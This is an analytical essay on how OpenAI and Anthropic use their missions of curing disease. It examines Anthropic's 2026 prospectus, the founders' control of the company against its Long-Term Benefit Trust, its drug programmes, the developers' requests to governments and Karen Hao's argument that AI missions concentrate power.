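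Little of OpenAI's planned computing depends on the promise to cure disease and solve climate change. The company expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, and forecasts $840 billion in revenue over roughly the same period. Investors who believe the revenue forecast have a reason to pay for the computing even if AI never cures a disease.

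### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. In a video for the sale, Amodei forecast that major diseases would soon be "relics of the past" and promised an "age of miracles" if companies handled AI properly, Financial Express reported.

Three months earlier, he had called the line about curing cancer a cliché. He evidently still believed the forecast, but he knew the promise sounded clichéd and chose to repeat it while his company was raising money. The claims in the prospectus, where false statements have legal consequences, were more restrained.

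In the video, Amodei also made the last step of the mission argument, saying that society would trust the company that "gets the risks right" to build the benefits. This treats safety as a qualification for leading the industry, and it could be correct. A company that caused a disaster would certainly lose that trust. But a company could also handle the risks well by staying small or by building only specialised models, and he offered investors neither option.

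Anthropic calls its mission the "Company Purpose", a phrase that appears 42 times in its 318-page prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company warned that it could not assure investors it would achieve this purpose, and it listed the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence as a risk. Such warnings are partly legal protection, since a company is safer if it has disclosed everything that might go wrong.

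The financial case for Anthropic's shares had little to do with curing disease. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect valued its market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Anthropic earns most of its money by charging for the use of its models, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists coding, research and analysis among the main uses. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

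The mission might even have lowered the share price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, raised about $86 billion that month without promising to cure disease, though it has a grand mission of its own. The video may still have persuaded some people to buy, but this evidence suggests that Anthropic could have raised a very large sum without it.

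The prospectus disclosed one delay for safety work, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down both the dangers and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators voluntarily but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. He also found that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic then delayed a training run by six weeks on its own at the end of November, so either his reading was too pessimistic or the company did not regard that delay as slowing the frontier.

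OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. The decision may have cost OpenAI little, since it was in talks that month with private investors who could value it at about $1.2 trillion.

### The founders and the Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission from shareholders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of the board through a special class of shares that pay nothing. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, as a trustee.

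Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. They can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on such votes. Together with employees, they can also overrule the Trust, which takes over only when enough of the founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust's members are better suited to running a company well than to judging the safety of AI.

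This arrangement may help the mission. Anthropic's shareholders cannot force the founders to hurry, and a public company under pressure from its shareholders might not have delayed a training run eleven days after it began trading. But the same share protects the founders if they abandon the mission. Patients, scientists and people who live near data centres have no vote, although Anthropic says it works for their benefit.

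### A supplier that develops drugs

In 2026 Anthropic also began to develop drugs itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. It will work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and only on the early stages, before tests in people. Anthropic said that the work fits its mission and that doing it first-hand should help it build better tools for the rest of the industry.

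The choice of diseases is some of the best evidence in favour of the mission, since a company that wanted only to make money from drugs would choose obesity or cancer. The second reason is commercial, however, and would justify a small programme even if none of the drugs worked. It would be easier to tell how much Anthropic is giving up if it published what it spends.

Drug companies are also Anthropic's customers. They may worry that a supplier whose models help with their secret projects is learning to do the same work and could later move into profitable diseases. Anthropic has so far avoided direct competition by its choice of diseases and by stopping before clinical trials. But it could change this policy more easily than a contract, and AlphaFold 3 showed that an AI developer may restrict access to a model when its sister company has drugs to sell. If Anthropic ever kept its best biology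 model for its own programmes, patients might lose more from the restriction than they gained from the drugs.

### What developers ask of governments

Developers want governments to provide electricity, data, favourable rules and sometimes money. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plans, OpenAI requested relief from differing state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic requested 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and stricter controls on chip exports. That October, OpenAI urged the government to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024, and to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

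In these documents the companies relied mainly on arguments about national security and competition with China, and less on cures. This is a reason to doubt that the promise of ending disease is what wins them favourable laws, although it may make officials more willing to listen.

OpenAI's 2026 paper on cures bears more directly on medical policy, because it shows that clinical trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug. A government that accepted this and wanted cures quickly would hire more people to review applications, publish the data from failed drugs and help researchers find patients. These reforms would speed up drugs designed by chemists as much as those designed by AI. They are unrelated to the state laws that OpenAI wanted relief from, since rules about testing chatbots do not lengthen phase 3 trials. More electricity is more relevant to cures because it might lead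 to more drug candidates, though these would still need places in trials.

The US government is acting on AI developers' promises through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy is to build a platform where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents, using government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. Its priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and critical materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

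The companies gain a large customer, valuable data and the standing of national partners. The programme could also spread capability if it gives university scientists access to computers that only a few companies could otherwise afford. The outcome will depend largely on who may use the platform and who owns the resulting models. The programme is based on the premise that AI can speed up science, which is the first step of the mission argument. It does not require the government to accept that any one company should be in charge, or that chatbots should reach the public sooner.

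### Missions and the concentration of capability

The journalist Karen Hao has made the fullest case that AI developers' missions serve to gather power. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on several hundred interviews, she compares the leading developers to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to civilise the people they ruled. She allows that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism, but she thinks it became a way to concentrate power. In her account, the mission attracts talented people to a great cause, helps the company raise money and overcome rules and dissent, and is so vague that leaders can reinterpret it to justify whatever they want to do next.

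The cases best support the third part of Hao's argument, since OpenAI used one mission to defend two opposite plans for its nonprofit. The first part also has some support. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, recently left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, according to The Decoder. But he had his own reasons, and very good pay could attract the same scientists. The evidence on money is weaker than Hao suggests, because investors have been given ordinary commercial reasons to invest, and those seem to be enough.

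She is also only partly right that the mission pushes rules aside. OpenAI's legally binding mission allowed two attorneys general to examine the restructuring and impose conditions. Had OpenAI started as an ordinary company, they would have had no charity to protect, and there would be no safety committee with a veto.

Developers reply that frontier research needs amounts of capital that only a few organisations can raise. OpenAI's spending plans support this, since the $38 million that Musk gave it would cover about two hours of its planned spending on computing. Investors also demanded changes. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion investment in 2025, kept the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

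By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then offered shares that would bring in roughly $56–63 billion more at the planned price. It needs the money because it has agreed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at about $800 billion. That need comes from its plan to stay at the frontier, so someone who believes that cheaper specialised models could find most of the cures can accept all these figures and still reject the plan.

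The need for capital also does not determine who should have control. Both companies sold shares worth tens of billions of dollars while giving buyers little or no say, so investors will evidently pay without being in charge. If the founders had given more control to people outside the companies, they would probably still have raised the money.

The other reply is that foundations and trusts already share control, and they do constrain the companies somewhat more than ordinary boards would. But OpenAI's Foundation is run mostly by the company's own directors, and Anthropic's founders and staff can overrule its Trust. Neither body has yet publicly stopped its company from doing something management wanted to do, except when OpenAI's board intervened in 2023, and that intervention lasted less than a week. This reply would be much stronger if the Foundation's committee halted a profitable release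 over Altman's objections and the decision held.

Google DeepMind has no such trust or foundation. Its founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet controls the company, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Google DeepMind has done more for biology than either of its rivals, so a developer can evidently pursue the science without a trust or foundation. But such a developer cannot promise that its discoveries will stay open if its owner prefers to sell them.
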